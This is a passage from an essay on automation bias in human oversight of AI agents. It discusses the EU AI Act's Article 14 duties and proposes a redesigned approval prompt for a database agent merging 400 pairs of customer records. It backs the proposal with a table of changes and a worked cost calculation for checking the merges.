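The Act names automation bias explicitly. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour.
- Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.
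- Interpret the output correctly.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system.
- Stop the system safely.

The amended *Article 113* postpones these duties, along with other high-risk rules, until at least 2 December 2027. The duties would probably not cover the database agent, but its designers could still use the list.

The second duty asks for awareness, but the results with the chatbot extension suggest that awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider could put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and still place a large green tick beside the approve button. Article 14 doesn't mention badges or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The first duty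 gives the strongest basis for objecting to a misleading badge, because people who misread the badge don't understand the system's limits.

Article 14 has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate verification matters because a second checker who relies on the first may check less.

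### The "Verified agent" prompt, rewritten

The original prompt showed only the request to merge 400 pairs and delete the leftovers, a blue tick and two buttons. Here is a version that applies the evidence:

> **Merge 400 pairs of customer records**
>
> Your instruction: "Merge duplicates. Never combine different customers."
>
> The agent will combine each pair and move the leftover records to an archive. You can undo any merge while they are there.
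>
> Birth dates: 12 pairs differ, 298 match, 90 have a date missing. This check covers birth dates only.
>
> Nobody has opened these pairs yet. Please open the 12 that differ and 20 chosen at random.
>
> New since the last audit: the agent uses a different model.
>
> [Merge selected pairs] [Edit the list] [Reject all]

| Change | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The blue tick moves to the catalogue of agents and becomes "Approved for use by IT, March 2026" | It can't show which merges are wrong, and an administrator granted it without a test | Carried over from websites and simulated AI systems |
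| The prompt quotes the instruction and describes the effect | The employee can compare the action with what she asked for | Tested on agents' requests by Hossain and colleagues |
| Birth-date results include the pairs with missing dates | She knows which pairs to open and is less likely to assume that the others passed | Carried over from news headlines and chatbots |
| "Nobody has opened these pairs yet" | She may otherwise assume that somebody has already checked them | Carried over from factory inspection; the wording is untested |
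| A random sample of 20 pairs | Over many batches, it shows how often unflagged merges are wrong | Calculation only |
| A notice about the new model | The audit may no longer describe this agent | Reasoning only |
| A button for editing the list | She can hold back a few pairs without rejecting the rest | Available in products; its effect on errors is untested |

Some existing tools already offer the last of these changes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes an interface by the software company LangChain that lets people approve, edit or reject an action. If the employee can only approve or reject, doubts about 12 of 400 pairs force her to delay the other 388, which gives her a reason to overlook her doubts. If the agent changes the list after she approves it, the interface should ask for her approval again, because she approved only the list she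 saw.

Delaying the deletions saves her more work than any change to the display. Suppose eight of the 400 pairs are different customers, and five of those eight are among the 12 pairs with different birth dates. If the agent deleted the leftover records at once, she would need to check any pair with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Even the pairs without conflicting birth dates have an error rate of about 0.8%, so she would have to open all 400, which would cost 800 dollars.

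With the archive, her threshold rises to 25%. The 12 conflicting pairs are well above it, since 42% of them are wrong, and the rest are far below it. She can open the 12 and the random sample for 64 dollars. If she catches four of the five bad pairs among the 12 and none of the three bad pairs outside them, four bad merges go through, but the company can still reverse them.

Deleting the archive later would bring back the original problem. About 1% of the merged pairs would still be wrong unless complaints had exposed them, so she would have to open every remaining pair before approving the deletion. Unless the law requires the company to delete the old records, it may spend less by keeping them than by checking them.
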